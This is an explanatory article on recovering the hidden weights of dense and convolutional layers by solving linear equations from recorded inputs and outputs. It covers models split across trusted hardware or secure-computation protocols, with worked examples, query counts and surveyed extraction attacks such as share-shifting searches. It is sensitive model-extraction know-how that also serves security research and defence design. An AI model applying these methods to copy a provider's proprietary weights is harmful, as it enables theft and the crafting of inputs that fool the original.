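# Recovering linear and convolutional layers exactly from their inputs and outputs

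## How a layer's inputs and outputs come to be visible

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of what it has learned is stored in layers that only multiply and add. The numbers they multiply by are the network's weights. Each of these layers is a set of linear equations, so someone who cannot read its weights but can record the layer's inputs and outputs can solve for them. Owners have reason to prevent this, because a thief avoids the expense of training and, according to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), can use the copied model to help construct inputs that fool the original.

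Normally, nobody outside the provider sees the values passed between layers. They become visible when the provider splits the model, running some steps in protected hardware or under encryption and the rest without protection.

### Layers and activations

A linear layer, also known as a dense or fully connected layer, takes a vector x of n numbers and returns a vector y of m numbers by the rule

y = Wx + b

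where W is an m × n matrix of weights and b is a vector of m constants, the biases. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus one constant. With weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, the input (3, 4) gives 2·3 − 1·4 + 1 = 3.

A convolutional layer, common in image models, works on a grid of vectors. It slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across the grid and takes a weighted sum of the numbers under the kernel at each position. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 2) on the input (2, 5, 4) gives 1·2 + 2·5 = 12 and then 1·5 + 2·4 = 13. The layer uses the same two weights at both positions, which keeps the number of unknowns small. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the image. A dense layer between two 32 × 32 grids of 64 channels would need more than four billion.

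Nonlinearities are fixed functions, with few or no learned weights, applied between the linear steps. The most common in the literature on extraction is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). Without nonlinearities, two linear layers in a row would be equivalent to one. Some papers count a linear step and the nonlinearity after it as a single layer, but it is safer to treat them separately because an observer who reads values after the ReLU can't see the negative numbers it replaced.

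An activation is the vector, or grid of vectors, that passes from one layer to the next. An activation pair is one input to a layer together with the layer's output for that input. A layer is exposed when its weights are hidden but an observer can collect its activation pairs. These terms also apply to language models. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the projections around the attention step and the two large matrices of each feed-forward block are linear layers, and they hold nearly all of the weights.

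### Rank, singular values and least squares

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Counting columns gives the same number. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first, while changing the second row to (2, 5) raises the rank to 2. When solving a system of linear equations, the rank of the coefficient matrix is the number of equations that add new information. For example, 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 10 adds nothing to w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 because it is the same equation multiplied by two.

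Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. A 2 × 2 matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), they are 3 and 1. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), they are 5 and 0, because the circle collapses to a line segment. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the last entry changes from 4 to 4.001, the singular values become about 5.001 and 0.0002. The rank is now 2, but a measurement error of a few thousandths would hide the change. In practice, one therefore uses the numerical rank, which counts only the singular values clearly larger than rounding error and noise.

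Least squares finds an approximate solution to equations that have no exact one. Suppose a layer has a single weight w and no bias, and the observer records the output 2.1 for the input 1 and 3.9 for the input 2. No w fits both, so least squares picks the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is (1·2.1 + 2·3.9) / (1² + 2²) = 1.98. When the data are free of error and there are enough independent equations, least squares returns the true weights.

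### From whole models to single layers

Solving equations for a model's parameters goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The simplest target was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum t = w·x + β and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Inverting the last step gives t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each probability the service returns gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns (d weights and the bias), and d + 1 linearly independent queries are necessary and sufficient. On models trained on public data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹.

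A hidden layer makes the equations nonlinear. For a small network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues therefore had to search for a solution by gradient descent. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, but such a search can settle on a network that does not match exactly. The equations are hard to solve because they combine the unknowns of one layer with those of the next. An observer who can read the activation between the two layers can separate these unknowns and solve one linear system per layer.

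### Why providers split models

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are the usual examples. A provider who ships a model to someone else's phone or server could in principle run all of it in a TEE, but TEEs are slow and often small. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown from shielding a whole model at up to 50 times. The model does not fit in the secure memory of the cheapest chips, which *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts at tens of kilobytes. Larger processors have more room, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) notes that a TEE on a CPU multiplies matrices more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU). So designers put part of the model inside the TEE and run the rest on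 an ordinary GPU, whose memory the owner of the device can inspect.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls this the mainstream paradigm, and two recent surveys give some idea of how common it is. Of the TEE designs for phones listed in *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), eight run the whole model inside the TEE, eight partition it, and three send disguised weights to an outside accelerator. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) classes 15 of 44 defence papers from 2019 to 2025 as "model segmentation". Neither figure is an exact count of designs that expose layers, because one of the eight partitioned designs divides the model between two TEEs and a few of the 15 compute everything inside a TEE. Both surveys also include research prototypes, and Huang and colleagues observe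 that mobile platforms still lack widely adopted software for running models in a TEE.

Newer hardware may reduce the problem. Some newer GPUs can join the protected area, so the activations need not leave it, though Saini and colleagues describe such hardware as hard to obtain or hard to secure. Huang and colleagues cite a design that runs an entire language model inside TrustZone using the phone's AI accelerator, which adds 5 to 28% to the wait for the first word and under 5% after that. The older figure of a 50-fold slowdown is therefore not inevitable. Splitting the model remains attractive where the protected area has no accelerator of its own.

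### One inference through a split model

Zhang and colleagues use an example network with four steps, which are a convolution, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second ReLU. If the TEE holds the two middle steps, the GPU runs the first convolution in open memory, where the device owner can read its input, weights and output. That output enters the TEE and passes through the first ReLU. The device owner can't see this step, but ReLU is a public function without weights, so they can apply it to the recorded output and know exactly what the second convolution receives. The second convolution applies its hidden kernel, and the device owner can record the result when it leaves the TEE for the final ReLU. The second convolution's input and output form an activation pair, and the next input to the network gives another.

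In *TBNet*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) described this leak in earlier partitioned designs and warned that an attacker could train substitute layers on the recorded values, but an attacker can reproduce a linear step without training. Liu and colleagues' remedy was to let data flow from the open part of the model into the TEE but never back.

How much the observer sees depends on where the cut is made. The comparison below applies four arrangements from Zhang and colleagues' catalogue to the same four steps.

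| Steps inside the TEE | What the observer has on the input side | What the observer has on the output side |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution and its ReLU | The network's own input | The values after the ReLU, with negatives set to zero |
| First ReLU and second convolution | The second convolution's exact input | The second convolution's exact output |
| Second convolution and its ReLU | The second convolution's exact input | The network's final answer, often just a label |
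| Both ReLUs, with the convolutions outside under disguised weights | Disguised inputs | Disguised outputs |

The "just a label" case in the third row is realistic. All 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked returned only the predicted label. In the first row, the ReLU replaces the convolution's negative outputs with zero, but it leaves positive outputs unchanged, so each of those still supplies an equation.

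The last row has become the usual pattern for language models because, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, matrix products make up most of the arithmetic and the nonlinear steps are light enough to run in a TEE. The TEE therefore disguises the weights and sends them to the GPU for multiplication, then removes the disguise's effect from the result. In their threat model, the device owner records every value that crosses the TEE boundary, but the true weights and the corrected result stay inside.

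### When encryption is the boundary

Activations also reach outsiders in systems that use cryptography rather than special hardware. A server holds the model, a client holds the input, and neither wants to show its part to the other. A common technique splits every number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, so that either share alone reveals nothing about the number. Counting modulo 16, for example, 5 might become 12 for one party and 9 for the other, since 12 + 9 = 21 and 21 − 16 = 5.

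The parties can compute linear layers efficiently on their shares, but not nonlinear ones. Computing a ReLU requires finding out whether a number is negative, which neither party can tell from its own share, and doing so takes dozens of rounds of messages. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which nonlinear layers account for 75 to 90% of the total delay.

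Linear-only encryption speeds up inference by keeping only the linear layers under cryptographic protection. The client receives the activations in the clear, computes the nonlinearity on its own machine and returns the result in shares. Each nonlinear layer then takes two rounds of messages, however complicated it is, and Li and colleagues report that inference becomes tens of times faster. But even a client that follows the protocol exactly sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, and can recover the weights by solving a linear system. Newer versions shuffle the activations before revealing them. The values also contain small errors, because the protocol scales and rounds them to integers.

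What the observer can recover depends on which values are visible and in what form. If a layer's inputs and outputs are both visible and unaltered, the observer can solve for the weights with ordinary linear algebra, though too little variety in the inputs or too much noise can make this difficult. If the system has shuffled, rescaled or masked the values, the observer must first undo those changes or find a quantity they don't affect. If only the model's outputs are visible, as with a language model behind an API, the observer has no activation pairs. The outputs of many queries together can still reveal the width of the model's last hidden vector, and its final matrix up to a change of basis.

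### What "exact" can mean

In the strictest sense, exact recovery means matching every bit of the stored weight. *Guess My Weight* (2026) does this using a chip's power consumption. The target was 1.43, which the chip stored as the nearest 32-bit number, about 1.4299999. An intermediate stage of the attack gave 1.4299961, which is 33 representable numbers too low, and the last stage found the identical 32 bits. The intermediate value would be close enough for most purposes, since multiplying an input of ordinary size by it changes the result only in the sixth decimal place. Solving equations on a computer normally gives this looser kind of equality, to within rounding error.

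Jagielski and colleagues point out that an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs of a whole ReLU network cannot identify its original weights, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, 3·ReLU(2x + 1) equals 1.5·ReLU(4x + 2) for every x, and the neurons of a hidden layer can be reordered if their outgoing weights move with them. The realistic goal is then functional equivalence, meaning a network that gives the same output for every possible input. *Normal Alignment* (2026) still defines success this way, up to reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. Functional equivalence is a far stronger requirement than high agreement on test data, which a copy with quite different weights can reach.

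Activation pairs remove most of this freedom. The recorded values distinguish 2x + 1 from 4x + 2, and each neuron's position in the recorded vector fixes the order. Shuffling brings back part of the ambiguity. Li and colleagues recover the weights only up to an unknown order of rows and columns, although a network assembled from them still computes correctly. Without shuffling, the pairs determine W and b uniquely if the inputs are varied enough.

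## Solving for a fully connected layer

An observer with N activation pairs from a dense layer can write all of them as one matrix equation. Let d_in be the number of values entering the layer and d_out the number leaving it. The observer stacks the N inputs as rows and adds a 1 to the end of each row. The result is the input matrix X, which has N rows and d_in + 1 columns. The outputs, stacked in the same order, form a matrix Y with N rows and d_out columns. The unknowns go into a matrix Θ, whose first d_in rows hold the weights (the transpose of W) and whose last row holds the biases. The layer's rule y = Wx + b then becomes

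Y = XΘ

The column of ones makes the bias a weight on an input that always equals 1. Each column of Θ contains the d_in weights and the bias for one output. The columns do not interact, so the equation is d_out separate systems with the same coefficients.

### A layer with two inputs

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, whose hidden weights are w = (2, −1) and whose hidden bias is b = 3. The observer records the output 3 for the input (0, 0), 5 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). The rows of X are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the equations are

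b = 3
w₁ + b = 5
w₂ + b = 2

The first gives the bias, 3, and subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. For the input (1, 1), which was not used in the solution, these values give 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which matches the layer's output.

Three pairs are not always enough. If the third input had been (2, 0), with output 7, the observer would have learned nothing new. Its row (2, 0, 1) is twice the second row minus the first, so X would have rank 2, and any value of w₂ would fit the three pairs.

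### When the solution is unique

The pairs determine Θ uniquely exactly when X has rank d_in + 1. If Θ and Θ′ both fit the data, then X(Θ − Θ′) = 0. At this rank the columns of X are linearly independent, so Θ = Θ′. If the rank is lower, there is a nonzero vector v with Xv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to any column of Θ then leaves XΘ unchanged, so infinitely many layers fit the data.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, proved that this limit holds even for an observer who picks each input after seeing the previous outputs. With fewer than d_in inputs, some direction v is perpendicular to all of them. Changing W by a matrix that acts only along v doesn't change any of the outputs, so the observer cannot tell the original layer from the changed one. A layer without a bias therefore needs d_in queries, and a layer with one needs d_in + 1.

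*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a design for confidential language models that relies on the same fact for protection. The client sees the products of m known rows with a secret d × d weight matrix, and because m is smaller than d, infinitely many matrices remain possible. That argument covers only m rows in total. If later requests supplied new rows for the same matrix, the rank of the known rows would rise until it reached d, and the client could then solve for the matrix.

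### Computing the solution

With more pairs than unknowns, rounding error usually leaves no Θ that fits exactly, so the observer uses least squares. Setting the derivative of the sum of the squared entries of Y − XΘ to zero gives the normal equations,

XᵀXΘ = XᵀY

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. XᵀX is a square matrix of size d_in + 1, and it has an inverse exactly when X has rank d_in + 1, in which case Θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. For the two-input layer, the normal equations are w₁ + b = 5, w₂ + b = 2 and w₁ + w₂ + 3b = 10, and the solution is again (2, −1, 3).

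Numerical software usually avoids forming XᵀX because doing so squares the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1), (0.0001, 0) and (0, 0.0001) has singular values of about 1.414 and 0.0001, so its rank is 2. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are 1.00000001, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. All four entries are then 1, so the computed matrix has rank 1 and the difference between the two columns is lost before solving starts.

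Two standard methods work on X directly. The QR decomposition factors X as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is zero below its diagonal. This reduces the problem to RΘ = QᵀY, which the computer solves from the last row upwards. The singular value decomposition (SVD) takes longer but also gives the singular values of X, which show the observer whether X has full rank. With either method, X needs to be factored only once for all the outputs. For 4,096 pairs from a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, QR takes under a trillion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in less than a minute.

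### How many pairs a layer needs

The number of outputs does not affect how many pairs the observer needs. A bias-free layer from 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs has 45,088,768 weights, but each pair supplies 11,008 equations, one per output, so 4,096 independent pairs supply one equation per weight. A layer from 11,008 inputs to 4,096 outputs has the same number of weights but needs 11,008 pairs.

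| Bias-free layer | Weights to store | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 inputs, 11,008 outputs | 45,088,768 | 4,096 |
| 11,008 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 45,088,768 | 11,008 |
| 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs, built as a product of rank 8 | 65,536 | 4,096 |

The last row describes LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a language model efficiently. The owner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. The two matrices contain far fewer numbers than a full matrix, but the update's effect on one input direction does not determine its effect on another, so 4,096 pairs are still needed.

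These widths are realistic. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists hidden widths from 4,096 to 8,192 for the LLaMA family. Collecting that many pairs is quick because a transformer applies its linear layers separately to each token (a word or part of a word). A 1,000-token prompt supplies 1,000 pairs for every exposed layer, so five such prompts can be enough for a layer with 4,096 inputs, provided enough of the input vectors are linearly independent. Repeating a prompt only duplicates rows.

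Depth does not increase the number of queries needed because, as Li and colleagues point out, one query yields activation vectors at all depths at the same time. The whole model therefore needs only as many queries as the exposed layer with the most inputs.

### Testing whether the block is linear

With exactly d_in + 1 independent pairs, a perfect fit is not evidence that the block is linear. X is then square and invertible, so some Θ reproduces the outputs whatever the block computes. For example, the formula 3 + 2x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂ is not linear, but it also returns 3, 5 and 2 for the three inputs in the worked example, so the observer would get the same weights and bias as before. On (1, 1), however, this block returns 5, while the fitted layer predicts 4.

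The observer should therefore leave some input-output pairs out of the solution and check the predictions on them. These held-out pairs need to cover a wide range of inputs. Suppose a ReLU follows the two-input layer. All four inputs used so far give positive outputs, which the ReLU doesn't change, so the test on (1, 1) succeeds. But for the input (−3, 0), the fitted layer predicts −3, while the layer and ReLU together return 0.

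The test matters for language models because many use a gated linear unit (GLU) as their feed-forward block, and a GLU is far from linear. It computes W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x), where σ is a nonlinearity and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the observer can read the vectors between the three matrices, each matrix can be treated as an ordinary dense layer. If the observer sees only the block's inputs and outputs, a linear fit fails on held-out pairs and a different method is needed.

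*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) describes a method for recovering such a block from its inputs and outputs alone. The method estimates the block's second derivatives from small changes to the input, then compares its outputs at x and −x. In the basic version, each starting point takes 4n² evaluations for n inputs, or 262,144 for a block with 256 inputs. On six layers of a Qwen model running in high precision, the median error of the recovered function was between 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.8 × 10⁻⁶. In four tests with 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, it rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the four reproduced all the stored weights. An observer who can also read the intermediate vectors avoids much of this work and error.

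### Observed and chosen inputs

The task is easier for an observer who can set the layer's input directly instead of relying on the vectors the model happens to produce. Given the zero vector, the layer outputs b. Given the unit vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, it outputs column i of W plus b, and subtracting b leaves the column. These d_in + 1 queries recover the whole layer without solving any equations, and the inputs are guaranteed to be independent.

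*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) describes this attack on a service that splits a fine-tuned model between client and server. The client runs the public base model, while the server keeps the private LoRA matrices and applies them to encrypted vectors from the client. Because the encryption hides the client's data, the server can't detect that the client is sending unit vectors. Zhang, Zheng and Bao therefore add randomness to the private layer.

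Kim and Lee found the same weakness in SAFHIRE, a system with linear-only encryption. Its protocol lets the client send any input and includes no check on it. SAFHIRE also shuffles each output vector, so sending the zero and unit vectors returns the right numbers in an unknown order.

In other systems the observer can only choose the prompt. They may then be unable to feed unit vectors to a layer deep inside the model, since there may be no text that produces them. The inputs they observe must instead be varied enough to recover the layer, but these have the advantage of looking like normal use.

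### Reading a dense layer through secret shares

Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, showed that a client can sometimes choose a layer's inputs and find its outputs without being shown either. They attacked hybrid protocols in which the server computes the linear layers on encrypted numbers and both parties compute each ReLU together on secret shares. The client learns only the final class label, but it can add any number to its own share of an activation. This shifts the true activation by the same amount, and the server cannot detect it.

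The client first looks for a point where two classes are tied, so that the slightest change to the scores decides the label. Suppose the unknown value entering a ReLU is −0.7. Adding 0.5 leaves it negative, so the ReLU still returns zero and the tie holds. Adding 0.8 makes the ReLU return 0.1, which almost always breaks the tie. The client narrows the range between these two shifts and finds that the tie breaks at 0.7, so the hidden value is −0.7. For a positive value, the client subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. The two shifts cancel until the subtraction makes the value entering the ReLU negative.

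Once the client can measure activations, it can find each linear layer's weights and biases by solving a system of equations. Chen and Fan simplify the system by having the client control the layer's input as well. The client adds a large negative number to every value entering the previous ReLU, which sets all of the ReLU's outputs to zero, and then adds its chosen values to those outputs. When the layer's input is all zeros, its output equals the biases. When only entry i is nonzero, the weight from input i to output j is (yⱼ − bⱼ)/xᵢ.

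The last dense layer has no ReLU after it, so the client can only find shifts at which two classes tie. Each tie gives the difference between two classes' biases or weights. The client never learns a constant common to all the biases or to all the weights from one input, but these constants don't affect the label.

Chen and Fan tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, most of them in convolutions. It took 45.8 model calls per parameter on average. The average relative error was 0.0007% for biases and 0.004% for weights. Kim and Lee give the total as about 500 million calls. The method needs so many because every activation requires its own search, and each step of a search requires more calls to the model. An observer who can read activations gets all the outputs of a layer from a single inference. Chen and Fan noted that protocols designed for dishonest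 clients stop the attack but require considerably more computation and communication.

### Nonlinearities next to the layer

The observer can apply a nonlinearity that comes before the layer, but has to undo one that comes after it. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) states that the simple attack requires the nonlinearity after the layer to be invertible or to have no effect on the values in question. The sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU are all invertible. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. If the constant is 0.1 and the output after the leaky ReLU is −0.2, the layer itself produced −2.

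After an ordinary ReLU, only positive outputs give equations. A zero output means only that w·x + b was zero or less. In the two-input example, the input (−3, 0) gives the inequality −3w₁ + b ≤ 0, which rules out some combinations of w₁ and b but does not determine either.

The observer must then solve for each output separately, using only the rows of X for which that output was positive, and those rows must have rank d_in + 1. An output that is positive half the time takes about twice as many pairs as before. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and a bias, an output that is positive 5% of the time takes about 82,000. If an output is never positive, the observer cannot recover its weights, but a copy that always returns zero for that output would match all the recorded data.

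SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU found in many language models, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As z decreases from zero, the result falls to about −0.28 and then rises back towards zero. A recorded value of −0.2 could therefore have come from a z of about −0.5 or about −2.4. Each positive output comes from only one z, so the observer can use only the positive outputs, as with ReLU.

### Neighbouring linear steps

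If two linear layers follow each other with no nonlinearity between them, and the observer sees only the two ends, the pairs determine a single merged layer:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The observer cannot recover the separate matrices, because different pairs can have the same product. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3, for example, has the same effect as multiplying by 1 and then by 6. In general, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix M. For the LoRA update, the observer recovers the product of the two thin matrices but cannot tell which pair the owner trained. That rarely matters to a thief, because the product is enough to reproduce the update, and the SVD can split it into two thin matrices again.

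The observer can subtract any linear part that is already known. For example, many networks add a layer's input to its output, so the recorded result is x + Wx + b. Solving then gives W plus the identity matrix, and subtracting the identity leaves W.

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits a layer's weight matrix W into a sum of two parts and keeps the more valuable part on a trusted machine. If the untrusted machine had access to the layer's true inputs and outputs, it could solve for all of W and subtract its own part to obtain the secret one. The protocol therefore masks the values it sends.

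Normalization steps also merge with the layer. During inference, batch normalization subtracts a stored mean μ from each output, divides by a stored deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. All four numbers are constants, so the combined step is still linear:

(γ/s)(w·x + b − μ) + β

Suppose a normalization step with γ/s = 4, μ = 1 and β = 0.5 follows the layer with w = (2, −1) and b = 3. The observer recovers the weights (8, −4) and the bias 8.5. These values reproduce the layer and normalization together exactly, but the observer can't tell that the original weights were a quarter as large.

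The normalization common in language models divides each vector by its own root mean square, which changes with every input. This division has no secret parameters, so an observer who recorded the vector before normalization can compute the result. The learned scales applied next merge with the weights of the following layer.

### A private last layer above a public encoder

An observer who can compute the layer's inputs does not need to record them. Many classifiers consist of a public pretrained encoder, which turns a text into a vector called an embedding, and a private linear layer, which turns the embedding into one score per class. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked such classifiers by sending them ordinary texts and running the same texts through their own copy of the encoder. The embeddings were X and the classifier's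 outputs were Y.

The attacker knows the embeddings but can't choose them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proved that randomly spread embeddings are linearly independent with probability 1, so n + 1 texts are enough in theory for embeddings of length n. In practice, they collected more texts and used least squares, because inverting the matrix of embeddings can be numerically unstable.

A further complication is that classifiers usually return probabilities, not raw scores. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the same result if every score increases by the same amount. The attack removes this unknown amount by subtracting the logarithm of the first class's probability from those of the other classes:

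log pᵢ − log p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·x + (bᵢ − b₁)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for class i. The right-hand side is linear, so the attacker sets the first class's weights and bias to zero and solves for the rest. The resulting layer differs from the original by the same amount for every class, so it gives identical probabilities.

The experiments used two sizes of the BERT encoder, with embeddings of length 768 and 512. The SST-2 task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and the MNLI task was to assign one of three relations to a pair of sentences. The owner had trained only the last layer in half of the targets, and had also fine-tuned the encoder in the rest. Agreement is the share of inputs for which the copy and the target gave the same label.

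| Task and encoder | Frozen: queries | Frozen: target's accuracy | Frozen: agreement | Fine-tuned: queries | Fine-tuned: target's accuracy | Fine-tuned: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 769 | 75% | 100% | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 513 | 70% | 100% | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 1,536 | 43% | 100% | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 1,024 | 45% | 100% | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

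With a frozen encoder the attack worked perfectly, but the targets it copied were poor classifiers. On MNLI, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, they reached only 43 to 45%. Fine-tuning the encoder made the targets much better. It also made the attack much worse, because the public encoder no longer produced the embeddings that the target used. The equations then had the wrong coefficients, and more queries could not correct them.

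Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues partly fixed this by first training a copy of the whole model, then using the copy to compute the embeddings and solving for the last layer from the same answers. With moderate numbers of queries, the combination was at least as accurate as training alone in 17 of 18 cases, with gains of at most about three percentage points. With few queries, it more often did worse.

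A proof in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) applies the same equations to image classifiers. It shows that attackers who have recovered the last layer exactly can design misleading images as effectively as if the owner had given them the weights.

New designs still pair a public encoder with a private last layer. *Gecko* (2026) keeps a one-layer private head and measures the risk of theft by training substitute models. After 6,400 queries, a substitute that reused the exact public encoder reached 55.81% accuracy, compared with 85.71% for one trained freely. Training substitutes is a weak test of such a design because an attacker who receives a linear head's scores can solve for the head directly.

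In *HE-OFT* (2026), clients compute the features themselves, so returning scores would let the linear attack recover the head in as many queries as there are features. The server therefore returns only the winning label. An attacker can still recover the head, up to a positive scale and a vector added to every row, by searching for the boundaries between classes. The number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the precision wanted.

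## Solving for a convolutional layer

A convolution is a linear layer with two restrictions. Each output depends only on the inputs under the kernel, so most of the possible weights are zero, and the remaining weights are the same at every position. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) illustrates this with a kernel of three weights, here called a, b and c, that slides over four numbers with a zero added at each end. The equivalent dense matrix has the rows

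(b, c, 0, 0)
(a, b, c, 0)
(0, a, b, c)
(0, 0, a, b)

and contains 16 entries but only three unknowns.

Solving for the dense matrix without using this structure would take far more data. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 map has 65,536 inputs, so solving for the 4.3 billion entries of the dense matrix and the biases takes 65,537 activation pairs. A single pair can be enough to solve for the 36,864 weights of the layer's 3 × 3 kernels.

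### The patch matrix

The observer uses the repetition by treating each position of the kernel as a separate observation. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel fits in four positions on a 4 × 4 input with the rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (9, 10, 11, 12) and (13, 14, 15, 16). At each position, the observer copies the nine numbers under the kernel into a row and appends a 1 for the bias. These four rows form the patch matrix. In this example, the hidden kernel has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −1), and the hidden bias is 1.

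| Kernel position | Row of the patch matrix | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 1 | 3 |
| Top right | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 1 | 5 |
| Bottom left | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 1 | 11 |
| Bottom right | 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 1 | 13 |

The first output, for example, is 1·1 + 2·6 − 1·11 + 1 = 3. The layer has ten unknowns (nine weights and a bias), so the observer needs more inputs.

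With several input channels, the kernel has a separate k × k block of weights for each channel, and the output at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = b + Σ K(p, q, c) · x(i + p, j + q, c)

where the sum runs over the k rows p, the k columns q and the C_in channels c. Ye, Evanusa and colleagues (2019), in *Network Deconvolution*, build the patch matrix for each channel and join the results side by side, using a standard function called im2col. A single column of ones then completes the matrix X, and each output channel has k²·C_in + 1 unknowns.

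All output channels use the same patches, so the equation is again Y = XΘ. Each column of Θ holds the kernel and bias for one output channel, and each row of Y holds the outputs at one position. The observer stacks the patches from all recorded inputs and solves by least squares, as for a dense layer.

### Counting equations

A 3 × 3 kernel with 64 input channels has 9·64 + 1 = 577 unknowns per output channel. One 32 × 32 output map gives 1,024 equations, so one image may be enough. Deeper layers usually have more channels and smaller maps, so they need more images. With 512 input channels there are 4,609 unknowns, and a 7 × 7 map gives only 49 equations per image, so the observer needs at least 95 images.

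| Layer | Unknowns per output channel | Equations per image | Fewest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, 64 input channels, 32 × 32 output | 577 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 3 × 3, 64 input channels, 16 × 16 output | 577 | 256 | 3 |
| 3 × 3, 512 input channels, 7 × 7 output | 4,609 | 49 | 95 |
| 1 × 1, 512 input channels, 7 × 7 output | 513 | 49 | 11 |
| 3 × 3, 512 input channels in 32 groups, 7 × 7 output | 145 | 49 | 3 |
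| 3 × 3 depthwise, 512 channels, 7 × 7 output | 10 | 49 | 1 |

Early layers can have far more equations than unknown weights. *StarNet* (2021), which trains generative models by solving linear systems instead of using gradient descent, gives an example with 2,880,000 equations for the 49 weights of a 7 × 7 kernel. Solving with a random selection of patches works well in practice, so an observer with a lot of recorded data does not need to use all of it.

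### Why enough equations may not be enough

The count gives only a lower limit, because some equations may follow from others. In the 4 × 4 example, the third row of the patch matrix equals the first row plus four times the difference between the second and the first. The third output follows the same rule, since 3 + 4·(5 − 3) = 11. The fourth row is also a combination of the first two, so the four equations have rank 2.

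More images of this kind would not help much. If brightness changes at a constant rate across and down an image, every 3 × 3 patch is a combination of a flat patch, a left-to-right ramp and a top-to-bottom ramp. Even with the column of ones, the patch matrix has rank at most 4 however many such images the observer collects, but solving for the single-channel kernel requires rank 10.

This happens because the patches overlap and the image is smooth. If the 16 input numbers were random, the four patches would almost certainly be linearly independent despite overlapping. But moving the kernel by one pixel on a smooth image hardly changes the numbers under it, so the columns of the patch matrix are heavily correlated, as Ye and colleagues point out. In natural images, they found stronger correlation between neighbouring pixels than between colour channels.

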